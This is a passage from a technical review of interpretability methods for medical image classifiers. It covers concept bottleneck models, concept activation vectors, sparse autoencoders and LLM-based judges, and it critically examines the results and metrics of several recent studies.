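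Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its predictions when its concept list is incomplete, whether or not the model leaks. That seems wrong for a CBM without leakage. Its 22 scores fully account for what the model did, including its mistakes, although they describe poorly what distinguishes the birds. This matters in a hospital because, if a skin classifier has 500 unlabelled units, one of them may respond to a ruler, and correcting the veil's score will not reveal it. Such shortcuts are a main reason many doctors want an explanation, but Espinosa Zarlenga, while accepting that they are a legitimate worry, sets them aside as a problem of neural networks in general.

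The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Parisini and colleagues mainly studied extra information hidden inside named scores, and showed that models with more of it tend to respond worse to corrections. They mention separate unlabelled units as one remedy for an incomplete concept list, but warn that a model may come to rely on these units and bypass the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga showed that a model can take in extra information and still respond to corrections, but concedes that some leaky models stop responding when the list is incomplete. The lung nodule network of Ali and colleagues resembles those failures, since no change to its attribute scores flipped a diagnosis. Nobody has yet reported whether the additional loss would fix a medical model like this.

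### Concept directions in a melanoma classifier

A CAV's name may also be misleading, because people name it after the images they used to find it. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways this can happen. Its experiments are two years old and mostly concern one type of image classifier, but they include a direct test on dermoscopy.

*Consistency* concerns the choice of layer. If the "veil" direction means the same thing in two layers, then a step along it in the earlier layer should have the same effect as a step along it in the later one. With f for the part of the network between the layers, a for the earlier layer's activations, and v₁ and v₂ for the two CAVs, this requires

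f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂

for every image. Nicolson and colleagues prove that this can hold only if f is a linear function, possibly with an added part that repeats exactly with every step of v₁. Real networks are very unlikely to meet this condition. In practice, TCAV scores from different layers usually pointed the same way but sometimes contradicted each other. In a network trained on everyday photographs, 14% of the combinations of concept and class showed substantial disagreement between layers.

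*Entanglement* means that a CAV represents other concepts along with its own. Nicolson and colleagues generated pictures of simple shapes in which only triangles were ever red, and trained a network to recognise striped triangles, whatever their colour. The network correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, so it probably did not use red. But the CAV for red pointed partly in the direction of "triangle", so red had a high TCAV score, which indicated that the network did use it. When red and triangles always occurred together, their CAVs were almost the same, as expected.

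*Spatial dependence* means that a CAV represents a concept in a particular place. If all the example images have stripes on the left, the CAV can come to mean "stripes on the left". In dermoscopy, this is harmless for findings inside the lesion, because photographers centre the lesion. It matters more for a ruler, which may lie along any edge.

For the dermoscopy test, Nicolson and colleagues trained a melanoma classifier with an AUC of 0.91 and built CAVs from Derm7pt. They used 12 clinical concepts from the dataset's expert labels and added three possible confounders that they labelled themselves: rulers, dark corners and dark borders. Each CAV came from 70 example images, and they repeated the procedure 30 times. They then checked how often the linear separator behind each CAV was right on new images:

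| Concepts | Images used as counterexamples | Accuracy of the separator |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical findings | Random | 50–65% |
| Clinical findings | Finding labelled absent | 60–75% |
| Rulers, dark corners, dark borders | Random | 80–90% |

With random counterexamples, some separators for clinical findings did no better than chance. Counterexamples that experts had labelled as lacking the finding worked better. With these, however, the CAV for "regular vascular structures" had a positive similarity (0.11) to the CAV for "irregular vascular structures", its opposite, and to no other concept's CAV. Nicolson and colleagues suspect the reason is that the two CAVs shared a set of counterexamples, lesions with no visible vessels. Both CAVs may therefore have partly represented the presence of vessels.

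The TCAV scores alone did not reveal a problem. Atypical and irregular findings scored high for melanoma, as a dermatologist would hope, and the scores mostly agreed across layers. They were similar whether the separators were right 55% or 70% of the time. Someone who saw only these scores could have concluded that the classifier reasons like a dermatologist. Nicolson and colleagues declined to interpret them because they did not believe that either set of CAVs represented the named findings.

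Rulers, dark corners and dark borders were easier for the separators to detect, probably because they are simpler to see. But even when a concept was detected well, it was unclear how the model used it. The ruler's TCAV score suggested a positive influence on melanoma predictions at one layer and a negative influence at another. The accuracy of the two separators differed by less than one percentage point, so there was no basis for trusting one layer over the other.

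### Tests in which the true concepts are known

Experiments on Derm7pt cannot show why a CAV or a CBM fails, because the fault could lie in the model, the labels or the list of findings. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) built artificial datasets in which they know the true concepts and control the labels. Of the 123 papers on concept bottlenecks they had surveyed, 72 used bird photographs, ten used Derm7pt and seven used CheXpert.

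One of their tasks is to sort pictures of fictional robots into two types. A hidden rule determines the type from body parts, such as the shape of the feet and whether the robot has knees. The feet come in ten versions, five pointed and five flat, but the training images include only six of them. An ordinary network reached 88% accuracy. The table gives the accuracy of CBMs with five different concept lists, before and after replacing all uncertain concept scores with correct values:

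| Concept list | Before corrections | After corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts from the hidden rule | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Concepts an annotator would list from the training images | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| The annotator's concepts, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| Concepts written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Single words chosen by CLIP | 74.2% | 68.4% |

Corrections made the CBM better than the ordinary network when it used the right concepts, but with the annotator's list it stayed about two points behind even after every correction. The annotator had listed the six versions of feet in the training images, while 40% of the test robots had one of the other four. For those robots, the correct answer to every question about feet was "no", so no correction could indicate whether the feet were pointed. The CBM classified 77% of those robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others.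 A radiologist who labels only the subtypes of a finding seen at one hospital could leave the same gap.

Skirzyński and colleagues also tried three designs that let additional information through, but none beat the ordinary network on the annotator's list, even with perfect corrections. One was the concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score. A detector trained on the robots with unfamiliar feet could recover the shape of the feet from these numbers with 99% accuracy, but a detector trained on the familiar feet was right only 30% to 90% of the time. The numbers contained the shape in a form that the final layer had not been trained to use, which makes it less likely that leakage will make up for a missing concept in new patients.

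The bottom three rows of the table are more alarming, because correct information made the models less accurate. The automatic labels may have been wrong, so that the final layer had learned from wrong values, or the final layer may have relied on leakage, which any correction would erase. Skirzyński and colleagues tested this by "correcting" each model with its own concept predictions, rounded to 0 or 1. In the veil example, this would turn both 0.10 and 0.30 into 0. Rounding didn't change whether the model predicted that a concept was present, yet accuracy fell by a similar amount. They conclude that the models had relied on leakage, and they report the same drop on two real datasets.

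This check is useful for medical models because it needs only images with known diagnoses, not concept labels. It can overstate leakage because rounding also removes legitimate information about uncertainty. For example, scores of 0.55 and 0.95 both become 1, although the first finding is more doubtful. A large drop in performance would still show that the diagnosis depends on more than which findings the model marks as present.

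In another experiment, Skirzyński and colleagues compared corrections from a simulated expert and a language model, both right about 80% of the time. The expert's corrections achieved 42% of the gain from perfect corrections, and the language model's only 11%. The expert's errors were spread evenly over the concepts, while the language model was guessing about the knees, the concept that the CBM most often got wrong. Clinicians' errors may also be uneven, since dermatologists agree far less on some findings than on others. If a model and its users tend to get the same findings wrong, the users' average accuracy will overstate how much their corrections can help.

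A reasonable rule can also remove most of the benefit of corrections. When Skirzyński and colleagues forbade a negative weight for the knees, the CBM became more accurate before corrections because it stopped relying on a concept it could not detect. But correcting all the concepts added only one or two points of accuracy, compared with about eight without the rule. A developer who compared only the uncorrected accuracies would have chosen the version that benefits less from corrections.

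The second task, checking completed Sudoku boards, shows how small errors add up. A board is valid only if all 27 rows, columns and blocks are valid. If each of the 27 detectors is wrong 1% of the time and the errors are independent, 24% of boards contain at least one error. At 3%, the share is 56%. Skirzyński and colleagues saw roughly this pattern when they made the images blurrier: each detector lost only a few points of accuracy, but the share of boards with an error rose from a quarter to more than half. With the seven findings of the dermoscopy checklist, a 3% error rate would produce at least one wrong finding in 19% of lesions. Few diagnoses require every finding to be right, so these errors would normally do less harm than in Sudoku.

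Skirzyński and colleagues caution that the robot and Sudoku benchmarks are simpler than real tasks. They expect a benchmark result to carry over to a real task when the mechanism behind the result is also present in that task. They see the benchmarks as a way to diagnose models rather than rank them.

### Flipped scores in ultrasound and chest X-rays

In *Beyond Explanation* (October 2026), Thapa, Quest and colleagues used interventions to debug medical models. They claim that flipping concept scores can separate causal findings from spurious ones. They worked with ovarian ultrasound images from the Mayo Clinic and 1,000 chest radiographs from CheXpert.

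Their method leaves the existing image model unchanged. A linear function converts the model's activations into the format of BiomedCLIP, a biomedical vision-language model, so that the method can score concepts described in words. A final linear layer then computes the diagnosis from these scores. For ultrasound, the method uses 34 concepts from clinical records, such as ascites and papillary projections (small growths on the wall of a cyst). For the radiographs, it uses ten concepts, which a program found by searching the reports.

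When the model gets a diagnosis wrong, an algorithm looks for a change in the scores that would make it right:

1. It computes the gradient of the correct diagnosis's score with respect to each concept, and ranks the concepts by the size of the gradient.
2. It sets the top concept to 0 and then to 1, and checks whether the diagnosis becomes correct.
3. If neither works, it tries all combinations of 0 and 1 for the top two concepts, then for the top three, and so on up to a limit.

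Suppose the final layer computes a score for cancer as 2 × ascites + 1.5 × papillary projections − 2 and predicts cancer if the result is positive. A patient with cancer has concept scores of 0.2 for ascites and 0.6 for papillary projections, so the total is −0.7 and the model misses the cancer. The algorithm starts with ascites, which has the larger weight. Setting it to 1 raises the total to 0.9, the prediction becomes "cancer", and the search stops. It would stop even if the ultrasound showed no ascites and the model's mistake was scoring papillary projections too low.

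In a linear layer, the gradient for a concept is its weight, which is the same for every patient, so the ranking contains no information about the image. A successful flip shows that the final layer gives the ascites score enough weight to change this prediction. It does not show that ascites is a sign of cancer, let alone a cause, or that the score responds to fluid in the image. Testing whether the finding itself matters to the whole model would require changing the image, as the endoscopy study did by pasting instruments into pictures, and checking whether the score and the diagnosis change as well.

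Thapa and colleagues then retrain the final layer on the altered scores, paired with the correct diagnoses. In the example, the patient without fluid would enter the training data as a cancer patient with ascites. The final layer already classifies these altered scores correctly, because the algorithm selected them for that. Retraining on them seems more likely to strengthen the layer's existing weights than to expose a spurious one.

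The clinical meaning of the flips depends on whether the concept scores reflect the findings in the images. Thapa and colleagues say that experts reviewed the ultrasound predictions and that they compared the X-ray predictions with the original reports. They present individual cases but give no accuracy for the concept scores, overall or for any single finding. They acknowledge that reports describe a whole examination, so a finding in the report may not be visible in a given image.

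Retraining had little effect on the diagnosis. On the first ultrasound test set, accuracy stayed at 0.850, below the 0.890 of the original models without concepts. On the second, which came from a different distribution, accuracy rose from 0.740 to 0.753. If this is the set of 644 samples that the paper describes, the increase is about eight images. The AUC stayed at 0.839, so the model was no better at ranking patients with cancer above those without it. A slightly different balance between false alarms and missed cancers could have produced the same gain in accuracy.

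On the chest radiographs, accuracy rose from 57% to 59%, a gain of at most 20 images in a collection of 1,000. The AUC rose from 0.69 to 0.75 for consolidation but fell from 0.83 to 0.80 for oedema (fluid in the lung tissue). Thapa and colleagues report neither repeated runs nor confidence intervals for these comparisons. They used held-out images both to search for flips and to measure accuracy, but do not state that the two sets were separate. If the two sets overlapped, the true gain would be even smaller.

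## Automated checks of discovered concepts

Measuring leakage and testing a CAV on new images both require concept labels. Patterns extracted by an SAE have no labels, so researchers check them with automated measures that don't require any. Two of these assess coverage by testing how accurately the concepts rebuild the activations and how much of the task a model can do from the concepts alone. Three assess recognition by testing whether a concept's top-scoring images resemble one another, whether its name agrees with patients' reports, and whether a language model accepts the name. None of the five measures shows whether the model uses a concept, because that requires changing the concept and observing the output.

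### Reconstruction and completeness

Researchers usually report reconstruction accuracy as R², or explained variance. It is 1 if the concepts reconstruct the activations perfectly and 0 if they do no better than the average activations.

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, connect reconstruction to coverage through two further errors. The fidelity error measures how far the output moves when the rebuilt activations replace the original ones. The completeness error measures how far from the original output the concepts would still leave us with the best possible replacement for the rest of the network. Suppose that changing the activations by a distance d never changes the output by more than L × d. Then

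completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

A good reconstruction therefore guarantees little when L is large. In the earlier example of a reconstruction that reversed a melanoma diagnosis, L was 10, so an error of 0.2 could change the score by up to 2, and the score changed by that full amount.

Kůr and colleagues also prove that three common ways of calculating a concept's contribution give the same answer if the decoder and the rest of the network are both linear. In that case, the contributions add up to the output for the rebuilt activations. That output can still differ from the original output by the fidelity error.

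The older definition of completeness, from Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, uses accuracy:

completeness = (A_concepts − A_chance) / (A_model − A_chance)

A_model is the classifier's accuracy, A_chance is the accuracy of guessing, and A_concepts is the best accuracy the classifier's later layers can reach using only information from the concept scores. If these are 90%, 50% and 80%, completeness is 0.75.

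A low completeness score doesn't show how much is missing. Suppose a classifier labels a lesion abnormal when an odd number of three findings are present, and each finding occurs independently in half of all lesions. Someone who knows whether two of the findings are present can still only guess the output, so a list of those two has a completeness of 0, and adding the third raises it to 1.

A score of 1 also doesn't guarantee that the concepts match the classifier's output, because this definition compares them with the correct diagnosis. If the classifier gets 10 of 100 images wrong and the concepts lead to errors on 10 different images, the two disagree about 20 images, yet completeness is 1. The completeness error of Kůr and colleagues would reflect this disagreement, which matters to anyone trying to explain the classifier's mistakes.

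Neither version tests the concepts' names. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that a list can be highly complete and still make no sense to people.

An SAE can also reconstruct activations well when it has found few of the real patterns. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known patterns, about 20 of them active at a time, and trained four types of SAE on them. When some patterns were much rarer than others, all four explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the patterns and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered patterns were among the most frequent.

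This is worrying for medicine, where a rare finding can matter most. The nested SAE, which Wesp and colleagues used on CT and MRI, was among the three that did badly. But the artificial data combined 32 patterns in each activation, which may have made the test harder than it would be with a medical encoder.

### A control with random weights

A more realistic check is to run the same analysis on an untrained network. Wesp and colleagues did this with 909,873 images from 1,228 CT and 616 MRI scans. The scans came from ten institutions, three of which they kept for testing. They compared two trained encoders, BiomedParse and the general-purpose model DINOv3, with a version of BiomedParse that had random weights. For each encoder, they trained 32 SAEs of different sizes and sparsities, then measured how well each SAE's units could identify the anatomy in an image.

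| Encoder | R² across the SAEs | AUC from the SAE's units |
|---|---|---|
| BiomedParse | 0.890–0.941 | 0.82 at best |
| DINOv3 | 0.649–0.841 | 0.85 at best |
| BiomedParse, random weights | 0.587–0.915 | 0.606–0.651 |

The best reconstruction of the random network was better than any reconstruction of DINOv3. A random network still gives similar images similar activations, so an SAE has some structure to reconstruct. But the resulting units contained far less information about anatomy. Without an SAE, the activations of the two trained encoders reached AUCs of 0.907 and 0.912. R² would also have ranked the trained encoders in the wrong order, since DINOv3 had the lower R² and the higher AUC. Wesp and colleagues conclude that reconstruction quality is not a sufficient proxy for meaning.

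Their headline result is that ten units retained 87.8% of BiomedParse's AUC. This sounds more complete than it is, because guessing has an AUC of 0.5 and would "retain" 55%. The ten units had an AUC of 0.878 × 0.907 = 0.796. Subtracting chance, as in the completeness formula, gives

(0.796 − 0.5) / (0.907 − 0.5) = 0.73

so the ten units kept about 73% of the part above chance. For DINOv3, the reported 82.4% becomes 61%. The correction matters even more for the random network, which retained 67% to 72% of BiomedParse's AUC by the uncorrected measure and 26% to 37% by the corrected one.

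The image search results have a similar problem. When Wesp and colleagues searched for similar images using only the five most active BiomedParse units, the results had an average similarity of 0.954 to the original image, compared with 0.976 when they used all the activations. They describe this as 97.7% of the full quality. However, searching with a single unit gave 0.93, so BiomedParse may simply place most images close together. The similarity of two randomly chosen images would be the natural baseline.

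These results show that a few units contain much of the anatomical information in the activations. They provide little evidence about the coverage of a diagnosis, since the encoders don't make one.

Wesp and colleagues also scored how well each unit's ten top-scoring images belong together, using the dataset's labels for 121 organs. The score is M = C × S. To calculate the coherence C, they take each pair of images, divide the number of organs that both show by the number that either shows, and average over the pairs. The specificity S is

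S = 1 − H / log 121

where H is the entropy of the organ counts, which is low when a few organs dominate. If all ten images show the same single organ, C and S are both 1. If all ten show the same four organs, C is still 1, but S falls to 0.71.

Each SAE's overall score was the average for its ten best units. Scores ranged from 0.356 to 0.714 for DINOv3, from 0.036 to 0.394 for BiomedParse and from 0.038 to 0.202 for the random network. The best SAEs on each trained encoder scored much higher than any on the random network, but some BiomedParse SAEs did no better than those on the random network.

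Coherence of this kind can differ from clinical meaning. A unit that responds to calcification anywhere in the body would score low because its top images show different organs, while a unit that responds to any slice at the level of the kidneys would score high.

### A language model as judge

To test whether the units could be described in words, Wesp and colleagues took the 100 units with the highest M from one SAE per trained encoder. MedGemma described each unit from five of its top-scoring images. In a separate run, it ranked five descriptions, the unit's own and four from other units, by how well they fit the same five images. It ranked the right description first for 83 of the 100 DINOv3 units and 70 of the 100 BiomedParse units, compared with the 20 per encoder expected from guessing.

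The 100 units were about 1% of the 8,192 in each SAE, and the selection favoured units whose images were already alike. The wrong descriptions came from randomly chosen units, so many probably referred to a different body part or type of scan. Telling an abdominal CT from a knee MRI is much easier than telling two abdominal findings apart.

Using MedGemma both to write and to judge descriptions is a further weakness. If it mislabels a spleen as a stomach when writing, it will probably make the same mistake when judging. Wesp and colleagues argue that separate runs with different prompts measure how well images match text, not whether the model recognises its own writing. This is reasonable, but it does not remove errors that both runs share. Both steps also used the same images, so the test doesn't show that the description holds for new images that activate the unit.

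In one small demonstration that went beyond those images, a language model picked units whose descriptions matched a request for abdominal CT slices from an elderly patient, and a search then retrieved images with similar unit activity. The search returned abdominal CT slices when it used DINOv3 units but chest images when it used BiomedParse units.

The dataset excludes pathological cases, which is the most serious limit for clinical use. The descriptions covered the type of scan, the imaging plane, anatomy and patient demographics. A score of 83 out of 100 is therefore evidence that some units correspond to describable anatomy, but not that any unit recognises a tumour or an effusion.

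Wesp and colleagues left the random network out of the judge test because of its poor results on anatomy. This was unfortunate, because random networks can do well on such tests. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on both trained and randomly weighted language models with up to about 7 billion parameters. A language model described the SAE units and then used the descriptions to predict where they were active. In many settings, the predictions scored similarly for trained and random networks, especially in the larger models. The units from random networks tended to respond to only one or a few words, which made them easy to describe but uninformative about anything the network had learned. The equivalent in imaging might be a unit that responds to bright images.

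Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the network. In one version, they started the concept directions at random and allowed each to turn by at most 37 degrees during training. On a trained language model, these restricted SAEs scored close to ordinary ones in automated interpretability (0.87 compared with 0.90). This shows that a score of 0.90 needs a baseline other than guessing. It doesn't prove that the ordinary SAEs had learned nothing, because a turn of 37 degrees leaves considerable room for learning.

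Most units in an unselected set may be hard to describe. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* tested 16,299 of the 16,384 units in an SAE for MAIRA-2, a model that writes reports on chest radiographs. GPT-4o described each unit, and a language model used the description to predict whether the unit would be active in up to 200 other examples. The F1 score, which combines the share of active examples found with the share of "active" predictions that are correct, was above 0.75 for only 288 units (1.8%) and below 0.5 for 7,500 (46%). A score of 0.75 is not very demanding, since always predicting "active" on a balanced set would score 0.67.

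The language models in that test received text, not images. A unit could therefore score well for "aortic tortuosity" because it responds to the phrase in a report, even if it does not respond to a tortuous aorta in a radiograph.

The same work also added a unit's direction to MAIRA-2's activations while the model wrote a report, then used a language model to judge what had changed. Adding some units' directions changed only the intended content, while adding others changed unrelated content or had no visible effect. Success shows that the direction can influence a report, but MAIRA-2 may still not have relied on it for any particular patient.

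### Chest radiographs and shuffled names

Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, came closer to testing clinical findings. They trained an SAE on the activations of MedCLIP, a VLM for chest radiographs, and used CheXpert's labels afterwards to check the units. For each unit i and labelled finding j, they calculated the correlation ρᵢⱼ between the unit's activity and the label. They then measured how spread out a unit's correlations are:

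pᵢⱼ = |ρᵢⱼ| / Σₖ |ρᵢₖ|

Hᵢ = −Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂ pᵢⱼ

The entropy Hᵢ is 0 if the unit correlates with a single finding and rises as its correlations spread over more findings. The average was 2.25 for the SAE's units and 2.38 for MedCLIP's own activations, equivalent to equal correlations with about 4.8 and 5.2 findings. The SAE's units were therefore only slightly more specific. Renzulli and colleagues chose this SAE because it had the lowest entropy on the same evaluation set, which probably exaggerates the difference.

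Entropy also ignores the strength of the correlations. A good detector of pulmonary oedema might have a correlation of 0.6 with oedema and 0.3 each with an enlarged heart and an effusion, which often accompany oedema. Its entropy would be 1.5. A nearly useless unit with a correlation of 0.02 with one finding and 0 with the others would have an entropy of 0 and so score better.

A second test checked the names on other images. MedGemma named each unit from 30 radiographs, half from the unit's top-scoring images and half from the middle of its range. It then received the name with 30 randomly chosen images that activated the unit and 30 that did not, and had to identify the images that matched the name. This tests recognition better than ranking descriptions of the same images, although MedGemma again evaluated its own output.

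Accuracy was at least 70% for 21 different descriptions of SAE units, compared with two for MedCLIP's own activations. However, the SAE had 8,192 units, of which about 5,700 were ever active, while MedCLIP's layer has only 512 activations. The descriptions that reached 70% therefore amount to roughly 0.4% of the active SAE units and 0.4% of MedCLIP's activations. The true rate for the SAE may be higher, because the count of 21 leaves out duplicate descriptions, and Renzulli and colleagues report a larger share of SAE units at high accuracies. But with 60 images per unit, guessing alone would put about eight of 5,700 units at 70% or higher. The best unit's accuracy of 82% is very unlikely to be due to chance.

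As a control, they shuffled the names among the units and repeated the test. Accuracy dropped, so the names carried some information about their units. The medical SAE studies would benefit from using this control routinely, since it requires only another run of the judge.

The control can't show which part of a name is right. The most accurate description was "Severe pulmonary edema with significant air trapping and subcutaneous emphysema". If the unit responds only to oedema, MedGemma could still use this description to sort most images correctly, but a clinician who read it would wrongly conclude that the patient also has air under the skin. Nine of the 21 descriptions mention oedema, and four describe a right-sided effusion plus something else. This overlap may reflect the splitting and merging of concepts that occur in large SAEs.

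### Agreement with radiology reports

Haque and colleagues used radiology reports to check the names that MedConcept gives to its units. For each patient, they took the names of the 25 most active units and used MedGemma to classify each name as supported by the report ("aligned"), not supported ("unaligned") or uncertain. This tests recognition directly, because it checks whether a named finding is present in a particular patient.

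On Merlin Plus, a collection of 25,494 scans, the median share of aligned names was about 0.30 to 0.35, or around eight of the 25. On AbdomenAtlas 3.0, which has 9,262 scans, the median was below 0.1, and the median share of unaligned names was above 0.8, or more than 20 of the 25. When Haque and colleagues included the top 35 names, agreement on Merlin Plus fell moderately, which they see as a sign that the most active units have the most reliable names.

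Differences between the reports could explain much of the gap between the collections. The Merlin Plus reports come from ordinary care at Stanford (Bassi, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Merlin Plus*). The AbdomenAtlas scans originally had no reports. Radiologists corrected outlines of tumours in the liver, kidneys and pancreas, and a program then turned the outlines into text (Bassi, Yavuz and colleagues, 2025, *RadGPT*). These reports also mention a few other abnormalities, such as a fatty liver or an enlarged spleen, but they don't cover most abdominal findings. If a unit correctly detects gallstones, its name would therefore usually count as unaligned. Haque and colleagues acknowledge that this label can mean missing documentation instead of an error.

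Another possible cause is that MedConcept names every unit, even when no phrase in its vocabulary fits. This would reduce agreement on both collections, but perhaps more on AbdomenAtlas, whose scans come from 138 institutions. The encoder, Merlin, was presumably developed on many of the Stanford scans and reports in Merlin Plus, so it may match images to phrases better on that collection.

The judge could also be at fault. Haque and colleagues used what appears to be a small version of MedGemma for a task that requires inferences, such as that "no free fluid" rules out ascites. They varied the randomness of its answers and found almost no change in the scores. This shows that the judge is consistent but not that it is accurate, because a judge that always answered "unaligned" would also be consistent.

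A simple first control would be to compare each patient's concept names with another patient's report. The vocabulary includes anatomical terms, and a name such as "liver" would fit almost any abdominal report. If agreement on Merlin Plus were 0.32 with the right reports and 0.30 with the wrong ones, most of it would not be specific to the patient. To isolate the effect of the reports, researchers could also generate AbdomenAtlas-style reports for the Merlin Plus scans and repeat the test. If agreement fell from about 0.3 to below 0.1, the type of report would be enough to explain the gap.

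To separate all three causes, a radiologist would need to examine a random sample of the unaligned names, looking at both the scan and the report:

| Finding visible in the scan | Finding in the report | Cause of the "unaligned" verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The judge misread the report |
| Yes | No | The report omits the finding |
| No | No | The name is wrong for this scan |

The last row includes both poorly named units and well-named units that respond when they should not. Looking at a unit's other top-scoring scans would help tell these apart. The radiologist's readings would be concept labels, but few would be needed. With 200 names from different patients, the share in each row would be accurate to within about seven percentage points.

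## Benchmarks as concept labels are removed

Datasets with concept labels allow a more direct test of concept recognition than automated checks do. Researchers hide some or all of the labels during training, then compare the model's concept scores with the labels on unseen images. The test needs separate results for concepts and diagnosis, because removing labels can reduce accuracy on one without reducing it on the other. A CBM whose "spiculation" unit responds instead to large, dense masses may still detect cancer well, but its explanations will be wrong.

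### A few labelled patients and a table of frequencies

Radiologists know roughly how often a finding occurs in malignant and benign lesions, even when a set of images hasn't been labelled. The hybrid CBM in *Less Annotation, More Interpretation*, published in August 2026, uses these frequencies to make up for missing concept labels. It was trained on breast masses and calcifications from CBIS-DDSM and on lung nodules from LIDC-IDRI. Every patient had a diagnosis, but the share with concept labels varied from 0% to 100%.

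For patients with concept labels, the model learns the concept scores from those labels, as in any CBM. For the others, it only has to match how often each concept occurs in each class. Suppose 60% of malignant masses and 5% of benign ones are spiculated. In each training batch, the spiculation scores should then average 0.6 across the malignant masses without concept labels and 0.05 across the benign ones without them. An extra loss penalises deviations from these averages.

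The frequencies also set the starting weights of the final layer, which computes the diagnosis from the concept scores. The weight for concept k starts at

wₖ = logit P(malignant | k present) − logit P(malignant | k absent)

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). Among 100 malignant and 100 benign masses, 60 malignant and 5 benign ones would be spiculated, so the weight for spiculation would start at ln(60/5) − ln(40/95) = 3.35. A weak penalty keeps the weights close to these values during training. A standard CBM starts with random weights instead.

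With concept labels for 10% of patients, the hybrid had an average concept AUC of 0.741 for masses, compared with 0.619 for a standard CBM. The hybrid was also ahead on calcifications (0.787 against 0.650) and, by a smaller margin, on lung nodules (0.642 against 0.597). The table gives averages over four shares of labelled patients (0%, 5%, 10% and 20%):

| Images | Method | Labels used | Concept AUC | Diagnostic AUC |
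|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast masses | Standard CBM | 0–20% of patients | 0.585 | 0.819 |
| Breast masses | Hybrid CBM | The same, plus frequencies | 0.716 | 0.825 |
| Calcifications | Standard CBM | 0–20% of patients | 0.615 | 0.763 |
| Calcifications | Hybrid CBM | The same, plus frequencies | 0.757 | 0.758 |
| Lung nodules | Standard CBM | 0–20% of patients | 0.547 | 0.672 |
| Lung nodules | Hybrid CBM | The same, plus frequencies | 0.629 | 0.773 |

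On calcifications, the standard CBM predicted the diagnosis slightly better than the hybrid did, but it predicted the concepts much worse. A developer who looked only at diagnostic performance would have seen no reason to prefer the hybrid.

The frequencies helped most when 20% of patients or fewer had concept labels. The hybrid's advantage in concept AUC was statistically significant even at 0%, where nothing in a standard CBM's training links its scores to the concepts they are named after. At 100%, the frequency loss applies to no patients, so the two models differ only in their starting weights and the weak penalty.

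"0%" is misleading for the main experiments, because the frequencies came from the concept labels of the training patients. Radiologists had already done the labeling that the method is meant to avoid. The developers also ran a fairer test, using rough frequencies based on general radiological knowledge, and the method kept most of its improvement over the standard CBM. The average concept AUC fell from 0.716 to 0.681 for masses and from 0.757 to 0.726 for calcifications, and hardly changed for nodules (0.629 to 0.626).

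Concept AUCs can also overstate recognition, because findings and diagnoses tend to occur together. Suppose a model ignores the spicules and gives every malignant mass a spiculation score of 0.6 and every benign mass 0.05. These scores satisfy the frequency loss perfectly. For the 200 masses in the example, the AUC for spiculation would be 0.81, although the score only repeats the diagnosis. The AUC among the malignant masses alone would be 0.5, so calculating it separately for each diagnosis would reveal the problem.

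Some of the hybrid's improvement may arise this way. Random starting weights lowered its average concept AUC for masses from 0.716 to 0.653, while removing the frequency loss left it at 0.719. The starting weights contain no information about what a spicule looks like, but they set the direction of each concept's score. If the weight on spiculation is positive, training on the diagnoses pushes the score up for malignant masses; if it were negative, training would push the score down, and the AUC could fall below 0.5.

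The developers suggest that good starting weights stabilise the final layer. In models trained without concept labels, weights based on the frequencies changed by less than 0.5%, while random ones changed by 85% to 152%. This fits their explanation but doesn't rule out that the concept scores mostly follow the diagnosis.

In a further experiment, the developers took the models trained with 10% of the concept labels and replaced their wrong concept predictions with the true labels. The diagnostic AUC rose by 0.011 for masses, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.139 for nodules. The gain for nodules is less impressive than it looks, because in LIDC-IDRI the same radiologists rated both the findings and the malignancy. Concept predictions on the right side of the cut-off kept their exact scores, so the experiment would not have removed leakage from them.

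### Copying labels from similar images

In placenta accreta spectrum, the placenta grows too deeply into the wall of the uterus, which can cause life-threatening bleeding. For *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) collected 671 ultrasound scans covering three levels of severity and 45 concepts. A medical VLM extracted candidate concepts, and two senior obstetric radiologists confirmed them.

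The HyperCBM model learns from a few scans with concept labels and estimates the labels of the others. For each unlabelled scan, it finds the labelled scans with the most similar features and averages their labels, giving closer scans more weight. If the three nearest labelled scans are at distances of 1, 2 and 2, their weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. If the first and third show lacunae (blood-filled spaces in the placenta), the unlabelled scan gets a label of 0.75 for lacunae.

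The model builds on SSCBM, from *Semi supervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), which also learns from images without concept labels. Yang and colleagues object that SSCBM compares images using features learned from everyday photographs, so they use features learned from the medical images themselves. They also add a hypergraph, a network whose links can join more than two items, so that groups of related concepts can influence one another.

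The table shows the results on placenta scans, with CEM standing for concept embedding model:

| Method | Scans with concept labels | Concept accuracy | Concept AUC | Diagnostic AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 10% | 77.5% | 0.576 | 0.831 |
| CEM | 10% | 71.2% | 0.535 | 0.860 |
| SSCBM | 10% | 73.8% | 0.563 | 0.887 |
| HyperCBM | 1% | 70.2% | 0.527 | 0.762 |
| HyperCBM | 10% | 81.6% | 0.644 | 0.884 |
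| HyperCBM | 100% | 84.9% | 0.715 | 0.925 |
| CBM | 100% | 79.9% | 0.646 | 0.889 |
| Ordinary network | None needed | – | – | 0.911 |

With about 47 labelled scans, HyperCBM recognised concepts about as well as a standard CBM with ten times as many. This is encouraging, but the test set had only about 134 scans, and the fully labelled CBM's concept AUC had a standard deviation of 0.073 over five runs. With 1% of the scans labelled (about five), HyperCBM's concept scores were close to chance.

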